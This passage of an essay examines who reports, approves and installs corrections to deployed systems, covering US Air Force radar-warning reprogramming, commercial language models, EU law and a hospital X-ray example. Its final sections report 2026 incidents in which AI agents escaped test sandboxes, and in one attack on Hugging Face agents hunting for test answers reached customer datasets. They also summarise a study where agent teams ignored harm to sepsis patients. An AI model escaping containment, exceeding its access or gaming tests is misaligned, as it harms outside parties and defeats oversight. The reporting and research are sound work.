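The case for letting operators report errors is strong, though most of the evidence comes from the field rather than controlled experiments. Users in Maven's early deployments and in the 18th Airborne Corps saw models fail in conditions that developers had not prepared for. Their reports need to reach someone who can check them and compare them with results from other sites.

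Consulting operators before an update is also well supported. The Marvin experiment shows that a team can perform worse when a new version no longer matches what its users have learned, and operators know what they rely on. A small further inference is that operators should have some influence over when their unit installs a version, so that they can practise first. The experiment did not test this, because players in the game had no choice about the timing.

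The forecasting experiments support letting people make limited adjustments to a system's outputs, mainly because people are then more willing to use the system. They are weaker evidence for letting operators choose a threshold, which changes many outputs at once. Maven's adjustable confidence level shows that armies can give operators this choice, but C4ISRNET's account does not compare operators who used it well with those who used it badly.

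None of these studies tested a right to veto an update, order retraining or decide what a model should learn next. They also did not examine whether people who could correct a system felt more responsible for its errors. The cadets who felt less responsible when an AI system advised them could not correct it, so their answers don't show whether being able to do so would have made them feel more responsible.

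An army could test a right to direct retraining fairly cheaply. The office could have the developer retrain the same version of the classifier twice, with the same time and money each time. Operators would rank the faults to fix in one retraining, and engineers in the other. Testers would then run both new versions on pictures from all forty sites, and units would practise with each before using it in exercises. The results would have to include the sites whose operators had been outvoted, because a version that most sergeants preferred might still mistake pipe trucks for launchers.

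## How the US Air Force divides authority over reprogramming

For decades the US Air Force has had to correct electronic warfare equipment that pilots already rely on, such as systems that detect or jam enemy radars. Its rules give operators, engineers and commanders different powers over each correction. The procedure was developed for equipment that uses stored data and fixed rules, not machine learning. But a pilot who sees the equipment fail has the same problem as the sergeant, because the people who can fix it may be an ocean away.

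### Why threat data go out of date

A radar warning receiver shows a pilot which threatening radars are tracking the aircraft. It picks up bursts of radio energy, measures features such as their frequency, pulse length and number of pulses per second, and then looks for a match in a library of known radars. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Air Force by the research organisation RAND, describes this technique as a memory game.

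Each entry in the library is only as accurate as the latest recording of that radar. Older radars had signals fixed by their circuits, so an entry could stay accurate for years. Newer radars generate their signals in software and can switch between them in seconds. Enemies are also likely to keep some modes secret until a war starts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile battery's radar has always sent 1,000 to 1,200 pulses a second, and the library gives that range. The crew then raises the rate to 1,500. A pilot flies past, her receiver displays an unknown signal, and a missile narrowly misses her. Widening the library's range to 1,600 would cover the new rate, but it would also cover a harbour radar that sends 1,550 pulses a second, so pilots near the harbour would start getting false missile warnings.

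### From the pilot's report to a tested change

The Department of the Air Force's Manual 10-703, *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), sets out what happens next. The pilot describes the fault after landing, and the wing's intelligence staff check debriefings for anomalies of this kind. The wing's electronic warfare specialist then writes an operational change request. This specialist must be an electronic warfare officer, a combat systems officer or an "electronic combat pilot", and so usually knows the pilot's job well. Aircrew and maintenance staff may ask for a change simply because they want the equipment to work better.

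Bases add their own rules. Beale Air Force Base in California manages the electronic warfare equipment of U-2 reconnaissance aircraft worldwide. Under Beale's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Programming* (2024), the specialist reviews feedback from aircrew and prepares change requests with the engineers who will do the work. The operations group commander, who is in charge of the wing's flying operations, confirms that the change is needed.

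The request goes to the major command, the headquarters above the wing, with a copy to the reprogramming centre. For most fighters this is Air Combat Command. It validates the request, ranks it against others and assigns the work. The wing proposes one of three priorities:

- **Emergency.** The fault might kill or seriously injure someone, for example, or leave aircraft without an adequate response to a threat when the situation demands immediate action. The centre drops everything else and works around the clock, aiming to release the change within 24 hours.
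- **Urgent.** The fault might injure someone or seriously threaten a mission's effectiveness. The goal is 72 hours, but the major command and the centre can negotiate a different timetable.
- **Routine.** The fault is minor and endangers nobody. The change normally waits for a scheduled update, which comes about every 18 months.

The pilot's near miss and the sergeant's pipe trucks would probably both count as emergencies. But the 24 hours begin only after the major command validates the requested change, and the manual sets no deadline for doing so. A headquarters could therefore leave two reports unread, as the distant office did, without missing any target.

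The centre's engineers work out how much the new radar mode matters. They ask intelligence analysts whether it is real, but start work without waiting for an answer. With the major command or the air commander in the theatre, they can decide to do nothing, change tactics, reprogram the equipment, or alter or replace the hardware. They send the affected units a "system impact message", which describes the problem and recommends what to do in the meantime. Pilots might hear within hours that they should avoid the battery. A similar message would have helped the sergeant long before anyone had retrained her classifier.

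If new software is needed, the centre builds it and tests it in a laboratory and, if necessary, in flight. The engineers also check that it works with the equipment that technicians use to load software and test the aircraft's systems. In an emergency, new threat data must still pass the laboratory test but go to units before the equipment check. The worst likely result is that a test set reports a fault that isn't there, whereas waiting could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

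Program managers, who are responsible for each type of aircraft as a whole, then evaluate the software and can call for more ground or flight tests. The centre recommends the change to the major command only after this evaluation.

### Permission to load, and the power to refuse

The centre sends units another message, which describes the change and the consequences of installing it or not. Its stated purpose is to help aircrews and commanders decide "when or whether to implement a change". If the major command approves, it sends an implementation message, which the Department of the Air Force defines as "authorization, not direction, to load software". The commander makes the final decision, with advice from the specialist.

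Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024) forbids anyone to reprogram the wing's electronic warfare systems without the operations group commander's approval, even after headquarters has authorised the change. The commander must first be briefed on the change's effects. At Beale, employees of BAE Systems, which developed the U-2's system, normally load the software themselves, but they too must wait for the commander's approval.

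Higher authorities can still override the local commander. Units must load changes on combat aircraft when "the appropriate authority" directs them to, and in an emergency they must carry out the reprogramming message immediately. The unit's commander then decides only whether aircraft may fly before the work is done. In a theatre of war, the air commander can delegate decisions on new software to a staff cell, which considers how lethal the new threat is and where forces are about to move. This is consistent with the argument for letting a senior commander set priorities.

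The rules are not entirely clear about how far a wing commander could resist an order to load software. The manual requires the wing commander's approval to load software on training and test aircraft. Luke's version runs two sentences together and seems to require that approval for combat aircraft as well. A commander who wanted to refuse would find some support in Luke's wording but very little in the manual's.

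| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Reporting a fault | Aircrew, technicians and intelligence staff |
| Requesting a change | The wing's electronic warfare specialist |
| Ordering a change | The major command |
| Building a change | The reprogramming centre |
| Releasing a change | The major command, after the centre and the program manager have finished their checks |
| Refusing a change for one unit | The unit's commander, unless a higher authority directs loading |
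| Installing a change | The unit's technicians or contractors, after local approval |
| Flying without the change | The unit's commander |

The pilot has little formal power. She can report the fault, but nothing in the manual requires the centre to show her the proposed fix. Her influence depends on the specialist who takes up her complaint and the commander who decides whether her aircraft gets the new version. Wood would probably want a handler to have more influence than this. But the specialist and the commander both work on her base, and the sergeant had nobody comparable.

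Separating release from installation also solves a problem faced by the forty units that shared one classifier. A wing commander who distrusts an update can keep the old version without denying the new one to anybody else. The commander will already have received a written account of the consequences of refusing, and so would find it hard to plead ignorance if an aircraft were lost. Because different wings may fly with different versions, configuration control requires units to report what they have loaded within 72 hours of finishing.

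Local discretion can also fail when a unit doesn't notice that an update has arrived. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) describes a fighter unit at Red Flag, a large American air combat exercise, that met a simulated threat missing from its data and "lost" several aircraft. Engineers in Florida sent an update overnight, in time for the next mission, but nobody in the unit knew it was there. The pilots flew without it the next day and lost again. After they loaded it, they survived.

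### Mission data and the operational flight program

The Air Force can move this fast partly because it separates two kinds of software. Mission data files contain facts about particular threats, such as the battery's pulse rates, and the responses to them. The operational flight program contains the algorithms that receive signals, identify them and control the jamming, but no facts about particular threats.

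The Department of the Air Force defines mission data as something that the command using the equipment can select or change, but operational commands cannot change the flight program. If a request affects the flight program, the centre has to pass the work to a support centre in Air Force Materiel Command, which looks after the service's equipment.

A change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so it needs no modification proposal, and the major command's operations staff can approve it by message. A new flight program normally needs a formal technical order, which the major command's operations and logistics staffs review. Engineers must test the program with the support equipment even in an emergency. If they discover during the work that the program affects how the system fits or connects with the rest of the aircraft, they must suspend the work until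 they meet the rules for modifications.

Mission data go through a lighter process but can still cause harm. Vedula and colleagues point out that these files affect an aircraft's behaviour in important ways and need full checks before use. The Patriot's overly broad missile criteria showed the danger in 2003.

Programmers also use the faster route for some changes that do not belong there. They told the RAND researchers that they sometimes put workarounds into mission data because a new flight program would take too long. A workaround makes the system respond correctly for the time being, but it may clash with the next flight program and require more testing. An army that made it easy to adjust a classifier's threshold and hard to retrain the model would create the same temptation. Units might raise the threshold every harvest for years instead of having the model retrained to recognise a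 pipe.

### Whether machine learning allows the same split

The army could treat parts of the truck classifier like mission data. The classifier's threshold and any library of vehicle outlines are separate from its learned parameters, so the army's operational commands could change them within limits that engineers had tested.

A neural network's learned parameters are harder to divide. A warning receiver keeps its method for comparing signals in one file and the facts about the missile battery in another. A neural network stores both in the same parameters, so retraining it on pipe trucks changes both. The retraining may be done for a reason as ordinary as adding a library entry, but the engineers have to test the result as thoroughly as they would test a new flight program.

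Developers can recover some of the separation through design. They can freeze the network and use it only to turn each picture into a list of numbers, which the software compares with a library of lists for known vehicles. A technician can then add a new vehicle by storing a few examples, without changing the network. This works if the frozen network already produces clearly different numbers for pipe trucks and launchers. If it responds mainly to long tubes, the lists for the two vehicles will be almost the same, and no new library entry will let the software tell them apart. The developer then has to retrain the network for all forty units.

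The manual already has a category, "missionware", for software that combines applications with tailored mission data and has properties of both mission data and flight programs. But it has no separate approval route for missionware, and learned parameters would raise the same question about which set of checks should apply.

### Why changes take longer than the rules suggest

In research from 2021, Vedula and colleagues interviewed people who do the work and asked them to estimate how long each stage takes.

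| Stage | Best case | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new mission data | Within a week | 6 months | Never, because the intelligence is missing |
| Writing a new flight program for the F-16 | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Testing an F-16 update | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Loading an update at the unit | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

Even an unscheduled change to mission data for one known threat could take weeks or months in the best case. That is hard to compare with the manual's 24 hours, which cover only the time from validation to release. A pilot who needs the fix must also wait for someone to collect recordings of the new signal and for someone to look at them.

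Some of the delay comes from necessary tests, and some from shortages. People interviewed by RAND described too few specialists, and updates that waited for test equipment and computers. Contracts let some manufacturers control the data that an aircraft collects, so the engineers may be unable to study a signal that the aircraft's sensors picked up. Flying units tended to have few intelligence staff, often junior ones without access to the main databases.

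Vedula and colleagues also found that requests depended too much on particular people and their professional contacts. Someone in a flying unit may notice a new signal without knowing how to request a change, and the people most likely to spot a need may lack the authority to act on it. Vedula and colleagues accept that headquarters has to vet requests, but think the present process causes delay and uneven quality. A unit without a good specialist seems to benefit much less from a formal right to request a correction.

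### Towards changes in hours, or in flight

The manual came out in June 2021, just before the Air Force formed the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing to bring much of this work together. It warned that the process would change as a result. Later base rules name new engineering organisations but keep much the same approvals. Under Beale's 2024 supplement, urgent requests go to the 350th wing and one of its squadrons, but approval still rests with the major command. Luke's instruction of December 2024 still cites the 2021 manual.

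The wing's main aim has been speed. In March 2023 it was evaluating a process called Agile Integrated Reprogramming, meant to suit wartime deadlines (Aronson 2023). That September, according to Breaking Defense, its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, set a goal of delivering new data within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat. He called this a "moonshot" meant only for the most dangerous threats. Under the old schedule, F-15s and B-52s received updates quarterly.

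Koslov wanted AI to help analyse the recordings and write the new files, but he wanted to keep the work in one place. The wing handles more than 70 systems, and he did not want to scatter its experts across Pacific islands. Keeping the work together would let data from the most advanced aircraft improve the files for all the others. But a mission might produce terabytes of data, and the Air Force had no way to send that much home so quickly. An Army general, by contrast, told Breaking Defense that the Army's reprogramming organisation could make adjustments "at the edge", close to the troops who meet the threat.

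A three-hour target leaves little time for a local commander's decision. If the engineers used all but ten minutes of it, somebody would have to notice the message, brief the commander and load every aircraft in the time left. The Air Force could respond by issuing more of the standing permissions that the manual already allows, which let units load certain changes as soon as the centre's messages arrive. Headquarters would no longer decide separately on each of these changes, but the unit's commander could still refuse them.

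Vedula and colleagues think that even hours will be too slow against the most agile radars, which would require changes in seconds or minutes. They propose packaging electronic warfare software separately from the rest of the aircraft's software, so that a change to one part requires less retesting of the others. They then want "adaptive" systems, which recognise variations in a signal by following rules that people wrote beforehand. The last stage is "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which a system uses machine learning to retrain itself during a mission. They estimate that reaching it by 2035 would require immediate and continuous investment.

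Self-retraining would bypass most of the procedure described above, because the receiver would change before anyone could request, test or approve the change. Its makers could fairly say, as the manufacturer of Matthias's lift could, that they had not chosen its current settings. The commander would instead have to decide before take-off whether to allow learning on that mission, and within what limits. Forty aircraft might also return with forty different versions of the system. Engineers could preserve some control by restoring the approved version on each aircraft after landing, and studying what the aircraft had learned before releasing any of it to others. Vedula and colleagues recognise that the Air Force would need new doctrine on when such systems may be used.

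It is unclear how close the service has come. Defense Daily reported a plan in the fiscal 2024 budget to give the wing an AI-based rapid reprogramming system, which would improve the data available for an aircraft's next mission. Colonel Larry Fenner, a later commander of the wing, said of cognitive electronic warfare, "I just don't see that we're there yet", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI*. He apparently said this in November 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that his remark is a poor guide to what is possible now.

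### Foreign buyers

Countries that buy American electronic warfare equipment have much less control over correcting it. Under the manual's definition of mission data, the command using the equipment may change the data, but the definition expressly excludes foreign customers.

A buyer's ability to reprogram its equipment depends on the support that Washington approves. Some countries may reprogram equipment themselves and receive a secret database of radar signals to do so. For others, the United States sends the database only to American government or contractor facilities, which write the mission data for the buyer. The buyer then flies with data that its own engineers could not have built and whose sources they are not allowed to see.

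American officials recommend which radars the database should cover, discuss the list with the buyer and check the final version against rules on disclosing secrets. The buyer pays. The Department of the Air Force prefers an initial database followed by two more at 24-month intervals. A headquarters office helps coordinate emergency changes, but the manual does not explicitly extend the 24-hour goal to foreign customers. Some sales also need a special justification from the American regional command and embassy team. Without it, the buyer may be denied data and lose the ability to update its equipment.

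This is understandable, because the database reveals what American intelligence knows about other countries' radars, and a careless buyer could expose it. But the arrangement leaves a foreign air commander responsible for pilots whose warning equipment another government corrects. The commander can ground aircraft, send them around the threat or accept the risk. If an aircraft is shot down because the library was out of date, an inquiry in the commander's country can question the commander, but it cannot make the American engineers explain why the entry was missing.

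## Commercial models: what customers can change and what they are liable for

A hospital that rents a language model is in much the same position as a foreign air force that uses American warning receivers. It relies on the system every day and answers to the people the system harms, but another organisation makes the most fundamental corrections. The hospital can usually do more than the air force, because it can change much of the setup around the model and can often switch to another model.

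### What the customer changes and what the developer keeps

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models on their own servers or a cloud company's. A customer such as a hospital sends in text or images and gets a response, but never receives the model's learned parameters. Engineers call a model offered this way a closed model.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a closed model to summarise patients' notes. A doctor notices that the summaries sometimes leave out an allergy that a nurse recorded in the middle of a long paragraph. The hospital's software team could rewrite the instructions sent with every request to ask for allergies first. It could connect the model to a tool, such as a search of the hospital's allergy register. Or it could add a filter, a separate program that compares each summary with the register and blocks any that omit an entry. The filter is probably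 the best option because it works even when the model misreads the notes, though it cannot catch an allergy that nobody put in the register.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune models. The hospital would upload several hundred notes paired with good summaries, and the developer's computers would train an adjusted copy for the hospital to use. The developer decides which models customers can fine-tune and by what methods, and normally keeps the adjusted copy on its own servers.

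The hospital can often stay on one dated version while it tests the next, but only until the developer retires the old one. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Doctors who have learned where the old version goes wrong may then have only two months to learn how the new one behaves. Players in the Marvin experiment had the same difficulty adjusting.

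The developer keeps control of updates, retirement and the base training, which gives the model nearly all its abilities. The hospital's instructions change none of these. An instruction to list allergies first works only while it accompanies each request and the model follows it, and the fault returns when someone deletes the instruction. An instruction also cannot give the model an ability it lacks. If a model cannot tell a collapsed lung from a fold of skin on an X-ray, telling it to look carefully will not help much. The hospital's instruction also protects only its own patients, because every other customer still has the same model with the same fault.

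With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the learned parameters and the customer, such as a hospital, runs its own copy. The customer can retrain the model, or refuse every update and keep the old version indefinitely. The developer can publish a better version but cannot install it on the customer's systems or recall a dangerous one. This suits a customer with its own engineers and test data. A customer without them has still become its own engineering authority, perhaps without noticing, and has nobody to send a fault report to.

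| Decision | Closed model | Open-weight model | A doctor's part, unless the hospital gives her more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tools and filters | The hospital, within the developer's rules | The hospital | Reports faults and suggests wording |
| Fine-tuning | The hospital, where the developer offers it | The hospital | Perhaps labels examples |
| Base training | The developer | The developer, though the hospital can train its copy further | Sends feedback, if there is a channel |
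| Choosing a version | The hospital, until the developer retires it | The hospital | Perhaps tries out the new version |
| Retirement | The developer | The hospital | None |

The last column has little in it because the developer's contract is with the hospital. A doctor may be able to rate or report an answer, but the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 let the companies use such feedback freely without obliging them to act on it. Feedback can change a model in ways that the people giving it did not choose, as when users' ratings helped to make GPT-4o too flattering. The 2025 terms also generally capped each company's liability to a customer at about what the customer had paid in the previous year. Developers revise their terms often and large customers can negotiate their own, so a hospital that wants a deadline for replies to fault reports, or longer notice before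 a model is retired, should ask for it before signing.

### Whose instructions prevail

Developers also decide what a model should do when instructions conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on this, and each trains its models to follow it. Anthropic calls a business that builds on a model, like the hospital, an "operator", while OpenAI calls it a "developer". This section continues to call it a customer.

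Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists three "principals" whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic itself, the customers who build on its models, and the end users. Anthropic may add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice, and wants Claude to put them ahead of ordinary helpfulness, but they must never conflict with the constitution. Lawfare reports that the constitution was released on 21 January 2026 and that its values override any other instruction or policy from Anthropic or a user.

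OpenAI uses a more explicit ranking. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither customers nor users can override the hard rules at the top, so the model should refuse a request for help in making a bomb. Most other policies are defaults, so someone who asks the model to make fun of them should get their wish despite a general policy against abuse. According to the *Model Spec* (2025), the purpose of this arrangement is to let people customise the model as far as safety allows.

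OpenAI's document sorts instructions into levels, while Anthropic's relies more on the model's judgement about values, but the result for the hospital is similar. It can set the model's task, tone and limits, and its instructions normally take priority over those of users. Both documents classify the doctor as a user, so the person closest to the errors has the least authority over the model's behaviour. If the hospital has told the model to keep summaries under 100 words, she may not be able to get the longer one she thinks is safer.

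Customers can use these documents to predict some refusals, but not to learn how to get a fault fixed. The law professor Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Anthropic's document gives little context on how the company uses it in training, and leaves unclear what the extra guidelines are based on and how they rank against one another. He also observes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and customers. Even a clear ranking would settle only which instructions the model should follow. It would not change who controls retraining, just as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not.

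### The EU AI Act

European law ties a company's duties to what it controls. The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives most duties to the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. It gives fewer to the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. A hospital is normally a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems, whose failures could threaten health, safety or basic rights, to follow the provider's instructions for use. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend its use.

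In the truck case, a duty like this would have required the army to stop using the classifier after the sergeant's two reports. But the Act gives overseers authority only over a system's use. Another article requires that they be able to disregard an output and stop the system, and neither article entitles them to any part in retraining it. Employers must inform workers whom a system will affect, but Article 26 does not require employers to consult them, and it lets deployers organise oversight as they wish.

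The Act would not apply to the truck classifier anyway, because it excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, did not change that exclusion.

The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety law, such as medical devices. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems. Until then, hospitals have only a vaguer duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, and the amendments expressly exempt them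 from guaranteeing any particular level of it.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Giving a system a high-risk purpose does not require technical skill. A hospital that wrote a prompt telling a general-purpose chatbot to diagnose X-rays might become the provider of a high-risk medical system without changing any of the model's parameters.

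The first provider then ceases to be the provider of that particular system. The 2026 amendments require it to help its successor by handing over enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for tests. The sergeant's army lacked much of this information. The help must respect trade secrets, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and the first provider need not help at all if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put that restriction in its terms for every customer. A hospital that made such a change anyway would have a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needed to carry them out.

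Regulators can order corrections too. Where the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office can require the company to bring the system into line with the AI Act within a reasonable time. It can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Other authorities remain responsible for medical devices and other regulated products.

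### Liability for updates, and for their absence

The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not provide compensation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to do that. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

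The directive treats software as a product, and its recitals count the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The court also presumes that a product was defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

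The idea of "manufacturer's control" is important for deciding who should correct a system. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Under the new rules, it cannot use this defence for software still within its control. It is liable for a harmful update and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or if it authorises someone else's modification.

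This is close to the principle in Wood's fairness argument, applied to companies. Whoever can correct a system is liable when a missing correction hurts someone. The developer of a closed model can update every copy at once, so it is plainly in control. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a new version but cannot make anyone use it, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as an ability to supply updates. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

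A contract cannot limit what a developer owes an injured person, so the usual cap on the developer's liability to its customer applies to a hospital's claim but not to a patient's. Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no general exclusion for military products, although a family suing over a strike in a foreign war would face many other legal obstacles before a court considered the manufacturer's control over the product.

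### A hospital fine-tunes its X-ray model

The same hospital has bought a model that flags chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung. The radiologists complain that the model keeps mistaking surgical drains for the edge of a collapsed lung. The hospital's data team fine-tunes it on 3,000 local X-rays, nearly all from adults, and compares the new version with the original.

| Invented figures for one year | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
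|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 900 | 400 |
| Collapsed lungs found in adults | 342 of 380 | 346 of 380 |
| Collapsed lungs found in children | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Collapsed lungs found overall | 360 of 400 | 358 of 400 |

The team checks only the false alarms and the overall detection rate, which has slipped from 90% to 89.5%, and releases the new version without comparing results by age. The original missed 2 children a year and the new version misses 8. One of those 8 is a boy whose X-ray waits for hours at the bottom of the list because the model did not flag it, and he suffers lasting harm.

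If this happens after August 2028, the fine-tuning probably counts as a substantial modification under the AI Act, because it changed the accuracy that the original assessment relied on. If so, the hospital has become the provider of its version and should have assessed the model again, documented the tests and set up its own monitoring. The fine-tuning would not count as a substantial modification if the developer had planned for it in the original assessment and specified the limits and tests. This approach resembles Gregory Allen's proposal that Pentagon officials approve a method of updating a weapon in advance. It would suit hospitals well, since few of them could assess a model from scratch.

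The family's claim depends on a different test.

| Who changed the model | Provider under the AI Act | Manufacturer liable to the family |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in a routine update | The developer | The developer |
| The hospital, choosing a threshold within the range in the instructions | The developer | The developer, if the model is defective |
| The hospital, through the developer's own fine-tuning service | Probably the hospital, unless the original assessment planned for it | Probably the developer, because it authorised the change |
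| The hospital, on its own copy and without the developer's consent | The hospital | Probably the hospital, for defects connected with the change |

In the third row, the two laws may make different organisations responsible for the same change. The hospital has the provider's duty to test the new version, but the developer pays for the harm if the testing is poor. The developer can protect itself by making the hospital agree to reimburse it, or by refusing to let customers fine-tune medical models. In the fourth row, the hospital counts as a manufacturer only if it puts the modified product into service. The directive defines this as first use in the course of a commercial activity, and a public hospital might argue that treating patients is not a commercial activity.

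Neither organisation could easily argue that the fault was undiscoverable, because a table with a separate row for children would have revealed it. The directive excuses defects that nobody could have found with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

Under these rules, the manufacturer has less reason to blame a radiologist who should have opened the boy's X-ray sooner, because her mistake would not reduce what it owes the family. She may still face a complaint or a negligence claim under national law.

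The children's ward staff had no part in this. The radiologists got the correction they asked for, much as the sergeant would have if the army had retrained its classifier on pipe trucks, but patients they seldom see were worse off. Neither law requires the hospital to consult the children's ward. It would be sensible to let each ward that relies on the model delay a release until the tests include its kind of patient. This would give the ward's doctors a veto over the test plan, which they are well placed to judge, and leave the training to the data team.

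The law may also discourage customers from making corrections. A hospital can become a provider by fine-tuning a model, but not by tolerating 900 false alarms. High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start will be exempt from most of them until someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A cautious hospital lawyer would therefore advise leaving an old model alone. The developer of a closed model has the opposite incentive, since it may be liable for failing to provide a safety update. On balance that seems right, because the developer usually has more data and engineers, but the hospital then depends on the developer to respond to fault reports.

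These rules could change before the hospital has to follow them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising both the law on medical devices and the list of product laws that the AI Act uses to define this group of high-risk systems. By August 2027 it must also specify where product safety law already protects people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements.

### When the developer is also the operator

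Many of these difficulties arise because the customer and the developer are separate organisations. Several incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 tested the alternative, in which one organisation builds the model, runs it and answers for it. During cybersecurity tests, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models in their own tests, so they could stop the agents, retrain them, rebuild the test environments and read all the records without asking anyone.

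The most serious incident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. After investigating, Hugging Face said the agents had been looking for the answers to a test and had gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August and commissioned an independent one. It said it was isolating its test environments more strictly, tightening access to the internet and adding monitoring. Anthropic investigated its own incidents and attributed them partly to a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet. It later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

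Both companies therefore made corrections within weeks or months, as one would hope when the same organisation has the evidence, the skills and the authority. None of their engineers had to wait for a headquarters to validate a request. But Hugging Face and its customers could not require OpenAI to change anything, and the public knew little about the incidents beyond what the companies chose to publish.

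California tried to supply that outside pressure. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators that agents had escaped its control over 80 times during tests, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the July attack, the company ignored signs that agents had already escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is true, OpenAI's position was worse than the distant office's, because its warnings did not have to pass between organisations to reach someone who could act.

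Boone (2026) emphasises in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, under which a court can order a defendant to end a danger to the community. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. The state also wants restitution, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

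OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and openly to understand and address the problem, and that California was singling it out for a difficulty that every major laboratory had found. The second point has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it does little to defend the tests. No court has ruled on California's allegations. If California won, a judge could order OpenAI to correct the way it tests its models, a power that nobody outside the company has had so far. The judge would still depend on OpenAI's engineers to design the correction.

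### A safety lead among AI agents

An organisation with full control over a system can still fail to use it if each person assumes someone else is checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams made up only of AI agents.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between treating enough patients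 with sepsis and staying within the budget.

The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models. The programmers in a team tended to finish their own modules without running the whole program on real data. When they did notice that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else or explain it away.

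Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system nor requiring programmers to pass safety concerns to the manager worked. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. The only reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a document, written by the manager at the start, that set out the safety requirements for the whole system.

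A statistical analysis supports the explanation. On average across the models, a single agent's programs caught 24 points more sepsis cases than a team's. The difference fell to about 4 points among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The safety lead's advantage over an ordinary team also fell, from 26 points to 6. The document's advantage hardly changed, so the document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious. The evidence was weaker in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. The study used only Claude models, and another Claude model read the transcripts and classified what the agents had done.

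This is the nearest thing to an experiment on giving the same party both responsibility and the power to correct. Responsibility and power had little effect when all the programmers were told they were responsible and allowed to fix any safety problem they saw. Passing reports upwards, which is roughly what the sergeant did, was no better.

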